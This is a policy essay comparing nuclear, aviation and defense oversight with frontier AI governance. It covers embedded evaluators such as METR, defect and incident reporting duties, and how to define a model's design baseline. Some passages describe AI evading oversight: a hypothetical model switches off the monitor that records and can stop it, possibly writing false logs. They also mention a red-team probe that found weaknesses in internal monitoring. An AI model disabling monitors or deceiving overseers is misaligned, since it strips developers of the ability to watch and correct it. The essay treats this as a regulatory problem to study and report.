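Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR staff use company equipment and have much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic compares the evaluators to resident bank examiners, although the wording of the NRC's rule is closer to Anthropic's description of the access.

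METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic in November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for 11 weeks and interviewed some 15 employees. That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, about 6 percent of the hours the NRC recently spent on an average application review. The team saw figures for training compute and unreleased models' test scores, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it did not have unrestricted access to those models or to internal systems.

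The METR team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic could redact anything in this study that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected.

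METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Earlier in the year, one METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that a small team with good access can find things the company has missed.

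### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI in September 2026, but the company has so far granted less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations:

- Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice.
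- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints and monitoring records.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training runs and find faults in them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may report whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish its results on such models, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

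Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, whereas an NRC inspector can talk to a worker directly.

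In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

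No published term allows these evaluators to delay a training run or a release at either company. Two of OpenAI's pilots are due to end on announced dates, and no US law requires either company to let evaluators stay.

### Who chooses the evaluator

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify some METR staff from auditing Anthropic. He also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

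The last point seems the most serious. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, apart from free use of its models, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Reactor owners do pay for the inspectors who visit them. But the NRC's inspectors are still more independent in one important way, because a reactor owner who dislikes their findings can't replace them, whereas an AI company could decline to renew an agreement and invite a more lenient evaluator.

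Anthropic's June proposals called this danger "evaluator shopping". In addition to the ratings, random assignment and common fund, Anthropic proposed exploring licenses for evaluators and having them certify their independence. Evaluators might have to disclose their funding and shareholdings, and wait before taking a job with a company they had evaluated. They would also have to review whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, and could generally publish anything that didn't reveal confidential information.

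Random assignment would deal with the problem most directly, but it needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and METR already works with both companies. Rating evaluators fairly would also be hard. Anthropic suggests judging them partly on the rigor of their public reasoning, but METR's reasoning in November looked weaker than it was because Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. An agency would have to read the full reports to rate the evaluators.

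### Which evaluations should be public

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries to decide who should evaluate advanced AI. The case for a public body is stronger when a failure could do great harm, when evaluators need sensitive information, and when a company's claims are expensive to check. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially "gray-box" and "white-box" ones, in which evaluators see some or all of a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit governance and security under public oversight, and could also run "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

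Current US practice is nearly the reverse. Private evaluators read training records and will study the internals of OpenAI's models, while CAISI, the government's own tester, has no announced right to do either. This may be sensible for now, since METR and Apollo have scarce skills and can start quickly. *Public vs Private Bodies* estimates that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this work. The recommendation rests on comparisons with older industries, where governments had decades to train inspectors, so it is a better guide to who should eventually oversee AI than to who could do the work now.

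### Whether officials learn what evaluators know

METR's findings inform the government only once they reach officials. The NRC's staff still have the reactor company trade secrets that the agency keeps out of a public report, but when Anthropic redacts METR's report, neither the public nor the government sees the redacted evidence. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question OpenAI's executives but is not a regulator.

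Officials can still read the published conclusions, and METR's president gave the Senate written testimony in September about incidents involving AI agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena could work for a single report, but Congress would have to know what to ask for, and the answer might arrive after the company had trained its next model.

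A simpler solution would be a law requiring that each unredacted report go to a named government office when the evaluator finishes it. Companies might respond by showing evaluators less, particularly after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, so the law would also have to guarantee the evaluators' access. The office would need people who could understand the reports, though far fewer than if it did the evaluations itself. Anthropic plans to publish by December 15 its own proposal for how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

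## Duties to report defects in nuclear, aviation and defense, and their counterparts in AI

Inspectors can miss a faulty part, and outside evaluators may leave before a problem appears. Companies that supply reactor parts, make aircraft or sell weapons must therefore report certain defects themselves, within deadlines that range from 24 hours to about ten weeks. Frontier AI developers also have reporting duties in California, New York and the EU, but most apply only after someone has been hurt or a model has become much more dangerous.

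### Suppliers of reactor parts

Two sets of federal rules are called Part 21. The nuclear one, in Title 10, deals only with reporting defects. The aviation one, in Title 14, covers the approval of aircraft and their parts in general (eCFR, *Applicability and definitions*), and only a small portion of it concerns defects.

The nuclear duty dates from a 1974 statute. The eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) applies it to companies that hold or seek NRC licenses, build reactors or supply "basic components", and to their directors and responsible officers. A basic component is a part the plant needs to keep its coolant in, shut the reactor down, or prevent or limit a serious release of radioactive material. The term also covers safety-related design, testing and consulting work associated with such a part.

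Suppose a contract calls for valves that close within 5 seconds, and the supplier learns that some of the valves it has delivered take 12. This is a deviation, meaning a departure from the contract's technical requirements. It becomes a defect if it could create a "substantial safety hazard", which is a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public. A deviation can be a defect even if no valve has failed and the slow ones are still in their crates at a plant that has never run.

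The deadlines run from "discovery", which the rule defines as the completion of the documents that first identify the deviation, so an engineer's worry about the valves doesn't trigger them until someone writes it up. The supplier then has 60 days to work out whether slow valves could create a hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report by day 60. Once it concludes that the valves could create a hazard, it has 5 working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who must notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30. The NRC may therefore first hear of a defect about 69 days after the supplier documented it.

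A small supplier that concludes it does not know enough about the plant to judge the hazard must tell its customers within five working days, so that they can make the judgment.

Officers who "knowingly and consciously" fail to report face civil penalties, as do license holders and applicants that fail to report. Willful violations can be crimes.

On March 30, 2026, the NRC extended these rules to plants licensed under its new Part 53. It may amend them again soon, since a Health Physics Society list of planned rules (HPS, 2026) includes Part 21 among the regulations that a new microreactor rule would affect.

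### Plants under construction

A company building a reactor must report defects under 10 CFR 50.55(e) as a condition of its permit or license. The definitions and deadlines match those of Part 21, according to the eCFR's *Conditions of construction permits, early site permits, combined licenses, and manufacturing licenses*. But the NRC explains that only the permit or license holder has to notify the agency under this rule, whereas Part 21 requires each supplier to report directly.

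The builder must also report a significant breakdown in its quality assurance program if the breakdown could have produced a defect, even if it didn't. For example, if staff signed off on safety-critical welds for a month without examining them, the builder would have to report it even if every weld later turned out to be sound.

The rule sets no penalty of its own, but the NRC can fine a company for breaking the conditions of its permit. The section was last amended in 2024. The counterpart for plants licensed under Part 53, *Reporting of defects and noncompliance* in the eCFR, has the same 60-day limit.

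### Aircraft manufacturers and defense contractors

The aviation duty starts later in a product's life. Section 21.3 of Title 14 applies to companies that already hold an FAA approval, such as a type certificate or permission to make replacement parts, so it doesn't yet cover Joby's air taxi. Applicants have other disclosure duties, which the FAA has proposed to spell out in a new rule.

*Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires a manufacturer to report any defect or failure that has led to one of 13 listed occurrences. These include an engine failure, a fire caused by faulty equipment, and a flight-control defect that interferes with normal control. Once a product has left the manufacturer's quality system, the manufacturer must also report any defect that could lead to one of these occurrences.

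The manufacturer must report within 24 hours after it "determines" that it has a reportable problem, or by Monday if the deadline falls on a weekend. The section sets no limit on how long that determination may take, so the deadline may not be as strict as it looks next to the nuclear one. The section specifies no penalty, although the FAA can impose civil penalties under its general powers. The FAA last amended the section in 2018.

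The Pentagon relies on a contract clause, *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement 252.246-7003, 2023). It requires a contractor to report every part designated as a critical safety item that doesn't conform to requirements. For other equipment, the contractor must report any "nonconformances or deficiencies" that may cause a death, permanent disability, an injury or illness requiring hospitalization, the loss of a weapon system, or more than $1 million in property damage. The clause doesn't define a deficiency, but the word seems broad enough to cover a dangerous part that meets every written requirement.

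The contractor must give notice within 72 hours of getting "credible information", meaning enough to support a reasonable belief that an event has occurred or will occur. It must follow up in writing within 5 working days. Subcontractors must notify the company above them and the government's contracting officers, if they know who those are. Giving notice doesn't count as admitting responsibility. The clause sets no penalty, so the Pentagon would have to use its ordinary remedies for breach of contract.

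Officials want early notice so that they can find other equipment with the same problem and investigate it, according to the Department of Defense's *Information Collection Requirement; Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS); Quality Assurance* (2026). The February 2026 overhaul of the procurement rules kept the clause. Under the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, contracting officers must include it when they buy covered systems and parts, even if these are commercial products. An AI model that the Pentagon bought off the shelf and built into a drone could therefore be subject to it.

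### How word of a faulty motor reached other plants

ABB Motors and Mechanical, a supplier to nuclear plants, had to evaluate the failure of a motor in a valve assembly. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 29, 2026* (2026) dates the event to April 28. ABB notified the NRC by phone and email on Friday, June 26. The NRC's operations center passed the notice to a regional duty officer and a group that handles such reports. On Monday, the NRC published a summary that anyone operating a similar valve could read.

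If April 28 was the date of discovery, ABB used 59 of its 60 days and then sent only an interim report, because it was still evaluating the problem. Other plants could learn of the possible defect 62 days after ABB did, but they still didn't know whether it was real.

Some suppliers also write to their customers. Engine Systems, Inc. supplies parts for emergency diesel generators, which power a plant's safety equipment when the grid fails. In January 2026, it found a problem with cylinder heads cast between May 2023 and August 2025. It faxed a report to the NRC and said its nuclear customers would get copies (*10CFR21 Reporting of Defects and Non-Compliance*, 2026). Each plant could use the part number and casting dates to identify which of its cylinder heads to check.

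Sometimes a customer finds the defect before the supplier does. The NRC's *Part 21 Reports* lists, under 2024, an interim report from the Columbia plant in Washington State about O-rings in solenoid valves made by Valcor Engineering. Columbia reported a defect on June 26, 2025, and Valcor sent its own interim report 62 days later, on August 27. Valcor had not necessarily missed the 60-day limit, because the limit started when Valcor itself documented the deviation.

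### Late and missing reports

In a 2011 audit, the NRC's inspector general found that the operators of more than a quarter of US reactors had a standard practice of reporting a defect under Part 21 only if it had caused an event at the plant. Reporting a defect under the NRC's separate rules on plant events also satisfies Part 21, and some operators apparently concluded that a defect without an event needed no report. The audit also found that, for at least eight years, the NRC had not fined any operating plant for failing to report a defect under Part 21.

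Another inspector general report, from 2022, found counterfeit, fraudulent or suspect parts in US reactors. The extent of the problem was unknown because the NRC didn't usually require plants to track such parts. An NRC spokesman told Carrier Management (2022) that nothing in the report suggested an immediate safety concern. Edwin Lyman, a critic of the industry at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the NRC should more strictly require plants to report and correct these problems as soon as they find them.

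The NRC's *Part 21 Reports* lists few reports, although the United States has more than 90 operating reactors and many more suppliers. A report from November 22, 2024, was number 36 for that year, and one from the South Texas plant on June 10, 2026, was only number 9 for 2026. The 60-day evaluation probably filters out many harmless deviations, but the 2011 audit suggests that this doesn't fully explain the low count.

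Defect reporting in aviation depends heavily on the manufacturer's own judgment, and a 24-hour deadline is of little use if the company decides it has nothing to report. In 2017, Boeing engineers learned that a 737 MAX warning meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing decided that this didn't affect safety and didn't tell the FAA for more than a year, until after the first crash.

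### What counts as an AI incident

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, Kwon and Casper report. In California the limit falls to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count there:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
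- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under California's law, a model's deception is the only kind of incident that can count when nobody has been harmed, and it counts only if it raises the risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's law is largely the same, but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

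The duty to report under the EU's code of practice also depends mainly on harm. A developer that has signed the code must report within 2 days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach. Kwon and Casper note that the duty applies throughout a model's life, so it could cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. The duty is backed by fines under the AI Act.

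Anthropic proposed a similar duty in its June framework, with the same 15-day deadline as California. Its list of incidents is slightly broader, because the theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt. The 15 days would start when a developer learned facts that should make it reasonably believe an incident had occurred, so it couldn't delay the deadline by putting off deciding whether one had. The agency would share reports with other federal agencies and national laboratories, but the reports would be exempt from public records laws.

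### A model that turns off its own monitor

Suppose a developer is running ordinary coding tests on an unreleased model. An engineer finds that in 3 of 400 tasks, the model switched off the program that records its actions and can stop it. The model did not try to hide this, finished the work correctly and did nothing else wrong. The engineer writes a report that day.

She suspects 20,000 examples of good programming that the developer bought from a data company. In some of them, programmers switch off logging to make their software run faster. The data company has sold the same examples to two other developers.

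The table treats the monitor as a safety function and applies the older rules as if they covered AI.

| Rule | Would anyone have to report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR Part 21 | The data company, if its contract ruled out such examples | It delivered a product that departed from the contract and could defeat a safety function. If it can't evaluate the problem, it must tell all affected customers |
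| 10 CFR 50.55(e) | Probably the developer | It found a possible defect in a product it is still building, and has 60 days to evaluate it or send an interim report |
| 14 CFR 21.3 | No | The developer holds no approval for the model, and the model hasn't left the company |
| DFARS clause | Only if the Pentagon is buying an affected model for a system where the failure may kill someone, destroy a weapon or do similar damage | The developer would have 72 hours from getting credible information |
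| SB 53 | Probably not | Nobody was hurt, the model didn't clearly deceive anyone, and the catastrophic risk may not have risen much |
| RAISE Act | Probably not | The same reasons |
| EU code | No | The model caused no serious harm |
| Anthropic's proposal | Probably not | The same reasons as under SB 53 |

If the model had also written false log entries to make the monitor seem to be running, that would have been deception. An ordinary coding test isn't designed to bring out such behavior. Even so, California's deadline would apply only if the behavior showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even an honest developer could decide that it didn't, because the three coding tasks were harmless.

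A nuclear supplier has to judge how much protection the public would lose if the part failed, but it doesn't have to predict a catastrophe. The developer in this case would consider what the monitor is for and whether anything else could stop the model once the monitor was off. If a second monitor that the model couldn't reach had recorded everything, the developer might reasonably conclude that the loss was minor and report nothing. But the same three failures would be serious if the developer was about to let the model start training runs with no other check on it.

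California's exception for tests designed to produce bad behavior widens the difference. If the engineer had designed the test to tempt the model into disabling its monitor, the result wouldn't count as deception under the law, however alarming it was. The exception has a sensible purpose. These tests are supposed to produce failures, and developers might run fewer of them if they had to report every failure to the state. But the tests are also among the best ways to find a weak safeguard before anyone gets hurt.

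California and New York might still learn of the failures from the regular summaries of internal risk, but perhaps not for months.

### What a defect would be without a specification

Part 21 depends on a written specification of what a component must do. In the invented case, the developer's contract might have required only "20,000 correct solutions to programming problems", and every example could meet that description. The data company would then have delivered what it promised, and Part 21 wouldn't require it to report anything.

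A general-purpose AI model has the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody has specified everything it must and mustn't do. Some developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, but models depart from these in small ways all the time, for instance by flattering a user or refusing a harmless request. A duty to report every departure would overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

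In aviation, section 21.3 avoids this problem by listing the occurrences that must be reported. A list for AI might include a model disabling its monitoring, reaching a network it was supposed to stay out of, or copying its own weights. A developer could apply such a list without a specification of the model. But the list would go out of date as models failed in new ways, just as the FAA's old wording on engine failure did with Joby's air taxi.

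It would probably be better to define a defect by the safeguards that could fail, as the nuclear rule does by listing what a basic component is for. A law could require developers to report "evidence that a safeguard used to monitor, stop or secure a model, or to prevent its misuse, could fail in a way that substantially reduces protection." Officials would need a list of each model's main safeguards, which would be far shorter than a full account of how the model should behave.

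AI safeguards are never perfect, and skilled users regularly get past filters, so officials learn little from the mere fact that a filter can fail. They could instead compare each safeguard's performance with what the developer had told them about it. If the developer had reported that its monitor stayed on in all of 1,000 trial runs, 3 failures in 400 runs would be a clear departure from that record. Developers might respond by claiming less for their safeguards, but that would make it harder for them to justify giving a model dangerous tools.

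The defense clause has the most suitable trigger for an AI law. The developer would report a problem within 72 hours of having credible information about it, and could finish evaluating it afterwards. The clause also states that a notice is not an admission of responsibility, which would make an early, uncertain report less risky for the company. An AI law should also adopt the construction rule on quality breakdowns. A developer that skipped its usual check of purchased data would then have to report the omission, even if the data turned out to be harmless.

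These duties would produce more reports than the AI laws do now, and some would be false alarms. The NRC's log for 2024 has a few dozen entries, which suggests that a duty based on possible failures need not overwhelm an agency. The number could be higher for AI, since some nuclear companies evidently reported too little, and AI models change much faster than valves.

### Telling suppliers and customers

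In the invented case, the two other developers that bought the same examples most need to know about the defect. None of the AI rules in the table puts a duty on companies that supply data, and none requires a developer to warn other companies about a suspected defect. California plans to publish summaries of the incident reports it receives, but only once a year from 2027 and without naming the developers. By the time a summary appears, the other two could have trained their next models on the same data.

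The data company probably couldn't evaluate the problem itself, since it has no frontier model to test. The nuclear duty to pass the question to customers within five working days would help here. The company would only have to know who bought the examples and tell them what the first developer had found. Under Part 21, suppliers must keep a record of their customers for ten years, and purchase contracts must state that the reporting rules apply.

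Extending such duties to every data seller would be excessive. The NRC exempts companies that sell ordinary commercial goods, such as bolts that anyone can buy. Whoever approves the bolts for use in a safety system must check the properties that matter, and takes on the duty to report defects. AI developers could do the same for most of the data and software they buy. But for power reactors, the NRC doesn't treat an item as an ordinary commercial product if the buyer can't verify a property that matters. A developer can read all 20,000 examples and still not know how they will change a model. This is a good reason for suppliers of training data to keep at least the duty to warn their other customers.

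Customers who run an affected model also need a warning. The developer's released model may have learned from the same examples, and a bank using it to maintain software could add a second monitor if it knew. But a warning could also teach attackers how to switch the monitor off. The NRC can publish ABB's report about a valve motor with little risk of this kind. Software companies face the same problem with security flaws, so they often tell the affected parties privately and publish the details once a fix is available. AI developers could do this too, and a government office could pass the warning to competitors if the developer wanted to stay anonymous.

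Engine Systems could tell its customers to look for a part number and a casting date. An AI developer can send a similar warning only if it knows which data went into which model.

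## What counts as the design of a frontier AI model

A defect report or an approval applies to one version of a product, so somebody has to record what that version is. Engineers call the record a design baseline, and a company can change it only by a set procedure. AI developers frequently retrain their models and connect them to new tools, and current rules differ on when the result is a new model.

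### How the older industries record a design

An aircraft's baseline is its type design. According to Peri's *Shop Talk*, an advice column for aircraft owners, this includes the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft's configuration, a list of those documents, and the materials and manufacturing processes that determine its structural strength. An inspector can check the thousandth aircraft from the factory against the same drawings as the first.

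For a certified reactor, the baseline is design information divided into tiers. Tier 1, the more strongly protected part, includes the conditions a site must meet and the tests the finished plant must pass. Tier 2 describes one acceptable way to satisfy Tier 1. Some designs also have a Tier 2*, for details that the NRC wanted to keep out of Tier 1 but didn't want the plant's owner to change without its approval.

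The rule for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the type of coolant pump Tier 2* protection for the life of the plant, but the dimensions of the main reactor buildings have that protection only until the plant first reaches full power.

A weapon gets three baselines as its design becomes more detailed. For the Navy's refueling drone, the functional baseline would state how much fuel the drone must deliver 500 miles from the carrier, and how the contractor will prove it can. The allocated baseline, which officials settle around the preliminary design review, divides the requirements among the tanks, the engine and other parts. The product baseline contains the drawings and software from which the factory builds the drone. The contractor has a first version of this baseline at the critical design review, and officials make it final after checking a finished drone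 against it.

### Which changes need fresh approval

Under FAA rules, a minor change has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that matters to airworthiness. The manufacturer can approve it by a method the FAA accepts, before sending the agency any data. All other changes are major. For these, the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* requires the manufacturer to show that the changed parts, and any others the change affects, comply with the regulations. The manufacturer makes the first classification itself, as the FAA notes, so how closely the agency reviews a change depends a good deal on how honestly the manufacturer describes it.

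Manufacturers can keep changing a certified aircraft for decades. The first 737 dates from 1967, and Boeing certified the MAX as a version of it. In 2000 the FAA responded to this practice with *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. Under this rule, the changed and affected areas of a derivative aircraft must meet the standards in force when the company applies to certify the change, not those the original met. The company can still use older standards if the FAA finds that the change isn't "significant", or that a newer standard would add little safety or be impractical to meet.

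A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. Turning a land plane into a seaplane would invalidate those assumptions. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the company needs a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again.

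A company can't escape these rules by making a large change in small steps. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) describes an applicant that wants to increase an aircraft's weight by 5 percent. If earlier changes increased the weight by 4 percent and 3 percent without a move to newer standards, the FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12 percent. Whether the company renames the model makes no difference. A change can also bring untouched parts back under review. Adding a fuel tank affects how fuel moves through the whole system, so the company may need new evidence about the old tanks.

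Even so, the rule leaves a lot to argue about. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep an older system of cockpit alerts after Boeing argued that meeting the newer standard would be impractical. Congress later told the agency to reconsider how it handles derivatives. In July 2026 an advisory committee was still proposing definitions of basic terms such as "substantial change" (FAA, *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report*, 2026). A study by the research organization Mitre found that a time limit on amending old certificates would bring "no clear safety benefit", Aviation Daily reported. Mitre saw more promise in applying newer standards to the most safety-critical areas.

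A reactor owner can depart from Tier 2 without asking the NRC unless the change meets one of eight main criteria. For instance, the owner needs a license amendment if the change would raise the chance of a known accident more than minimally, or make a different type of accident possible. An owner could also make a plant look safer by changing the calculation, so replacing a method used in the safety analysis requires an amendment too, unless the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose.

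Protecting too much of a design wastes effort. During the construction of two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle, the owner needed nearly 200 license amendments. In its proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC acknowledges that some of the requests had little or no safety importance. In one case, the owner needed permission to edit a bibliography because the whole document containing it had Tier 2* status.

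The proposal would turn Tier 1 information into Tier 2 once a plant first reaches full power. The NRC recognized that, in the worst case, an owner could then permanently remove some equipment for limiting severe accidents without asking the agency. It would therefore extend its criteria for changes so that they cover all severe accidents.

Pentagon contracts usually sort design changes by their effect on both the weapon and the contract. A contractor needs approval for a change that affects performance, safety, fit with other equipment, price or schedule. For a minor change, such as correcting a drawing, officials generally just confirm that the contractor was right to call it minor.

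### What officials could review

The earliest thing officials could review is the training plan. It would show how large the model will be, where its data comes from, and when the developer intends to pause training to test it. Officials might notice that the data includes thousands of papers on dangerous viruses, or that the developer has planned no tests before its staff start using the model. But they would learn little from the plan about how good the model will be at hacking.

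Officials could directly test a checkpoint's hacking ability, perhaps months before release, but the results go out of date as training continues. A checkpoint from before post-training may also do badly simply because it hasn't learned to follow instructions.

The final weights are the most exact record of a model's design. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights file, which officials can later use to confirm that the weights haven't changed. If officials had the weights themselves, they could run any test they liked, including tests without the usual safeguards. But the weights alone don't show what the model can do with a web browser and a day to work, or how well the company's filters stop misuse.

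Officials could instead review the whole system, meaning the model together with its filters, instructions and tools. Customers use the whole system, so reviewing it is the best way to judge ordinary use. This review would reveal less about what a thief could do with the weights. The system also changes most often, since a developer can add a tool in an afternoon.

Reviewing related models together would save work. With Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for instance, officials could test the shared model's abilities once and then examine each set of safeguards. But a variant could behave differently from the others. A developer might fine-tune one model on biology data, for example, and still rely on the group's earlier test results.

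The broadest definition of the design covers the developer's whole process, including how it tests models, protects them from theft and decides who may use them. Officials would learn about risks that no single model test could show, such as an employee who could copy the weights without anyone noticing. But a sound process could still produce a dangerous model, and officials who looked only at the process might miss it.

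I think officials should base release decisions mainly on the system, as long as they also test the weights without safeguards. Before release, they would have to rely on the plan and the checkpoints.

### Why the design is partly discovered after training

An airliner's drawings identify the aircraft and let engineers predict how it will behave. Engineers can calculate a wing's lift from its shape and weight before anyone builds it, and flight tests mostly confirm or correct the calculation.

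A model's weights specify it more exactly than any drawing could, because every copy is identical. They are much less useful for predicting what the model will do, because researchers can explain only some of how the weights produce its behavior. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they can't tell from this whether it will be able to break into a bank's computers. Anthropic learned how capable Claude Mythos Preview was from signs that appeared during training.

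Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that any dangerous properties in a model will probably develop during training, after officials would have reviewed the plan.

The closest precedent for a useful AI baseline is the weapon's functional baseline, which describes performance. For AI, the record would list the fingerprint of the weights, the safeguards, the tools, how long the model may work on its own, and its scores on agreed tests. The Navy can write down the fuel requirement before anyone designs the drone, but much of the AI record would have to wait until the developer had measured the model. The record would also include only the abilities that somebody thought to test.

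The nuclear rule on changing methods would help here. A model can seem unchanged because the developer gave it less time on the new test or wrote worse instructions for it. A developer that changes a test should also have to run the old version at least once, so that officials can compare the results.

### How current rules define a new model

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, after any smaller experiments. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of that same life, so a company can't avoid its duties by calling a retrained model a new experiment.

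A different test applies to outside companies that modify a model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that means more than 10^26. People can remove much of a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of that, so the test is a poor guide to danger. It mainly spares thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models from a developer's duties.

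For the developer, the more important question is when a change requires a new account of the risks. The EU's code requires an updated model report when a change undermines the earlier case for safety. Kwon and Casper note that the code's examples include giving the model more tools or more computing power to use while it works. The report may therefore need updating even if the weights stay the same. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish updating the report before putting the changed model on the market.

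California's SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same. Neither law has a test for substantial modification. A large developer must explain in its published safety plan how it decides whether a modification is substantial. It can loosen its criteria, but must publish any material change to the plan within 30 days.

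Anthropic's June 2026 framework calls for a new system card when a developer offers a model for general access and the model meets either of two conditions. Either it is materially more capable, in at least one of the four risk categories, than anything the developer has deployed before, or it has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model that was at least comparably capable. The introduction to this part of the framework also mentions adding "a major new capability", but the detailed provision doesn't, so it is unclear whether new tools for an old model would count.

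### One model over a year

Imagine that a large California developer releases a model called Heron in January, with every document the rules require. Heron solves 40 of 100 hacking challenges. The developer's case for safety rests on Heron staying below 50 and on a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The developer then makes four changes:

- In March, it trains Heron for three more weeks and replaces the public version with a new checkpoint, which solves 46 challenges.
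- In June, it fine-tunes a copy on the company's own code, for staff only. The copy solves 55.
- In September, it turns off the biology filter for 200 drug companies whose identities it has checked.
- In November, it gives the public version a web browser and a command line, and lets it work for a day instead of ten minutes. The weights are still those from March, but Heron now solves 70.

The last column of the table applies the FAA's rules as if they covered AI.

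| Change | EU code | California and New York | Anthropic's proposal | FAA's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: new checkpoint | Probably no update, since the case for safety still holds | A new report only if the developer considers the change substantial | Probably no system card, since the gain is small | A major change, so the developer needs approval |
| June: fine-tuned copy for staff | Probably an update, since the copy exceeds 50 | No public report, but officials may hear of it in the next quarterly summary | No system card, but possibly an entry in the next risk report | Approval or an experimental certificate before anyone uses it |
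| September: filter off for some customers | An update, unless checking customers protects as well as the filter did | Depends on the developer's criteria | No system card, since access isn't general | Probably significant, since the approval assumed the filter was on |
| November: tools and more time | An update before release | Depends on the developer's criteria | A system card, if adding tools counts as deploying a more capable model | Significant, since the model is working outside the conditions in its approval |

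The EU code would cover the most of any of the AI rules, although it relies on the developer's judgment. It might even apply to the June copy while the dispute about purely internal models remains unsettled, because Heron is already on the European market and the copy is arguably still Heron under the Commission's guidelines. In California and New York, a developer with lenient criteria might publish nothing new all year, even though Heron's score had risen from 40 to 70.

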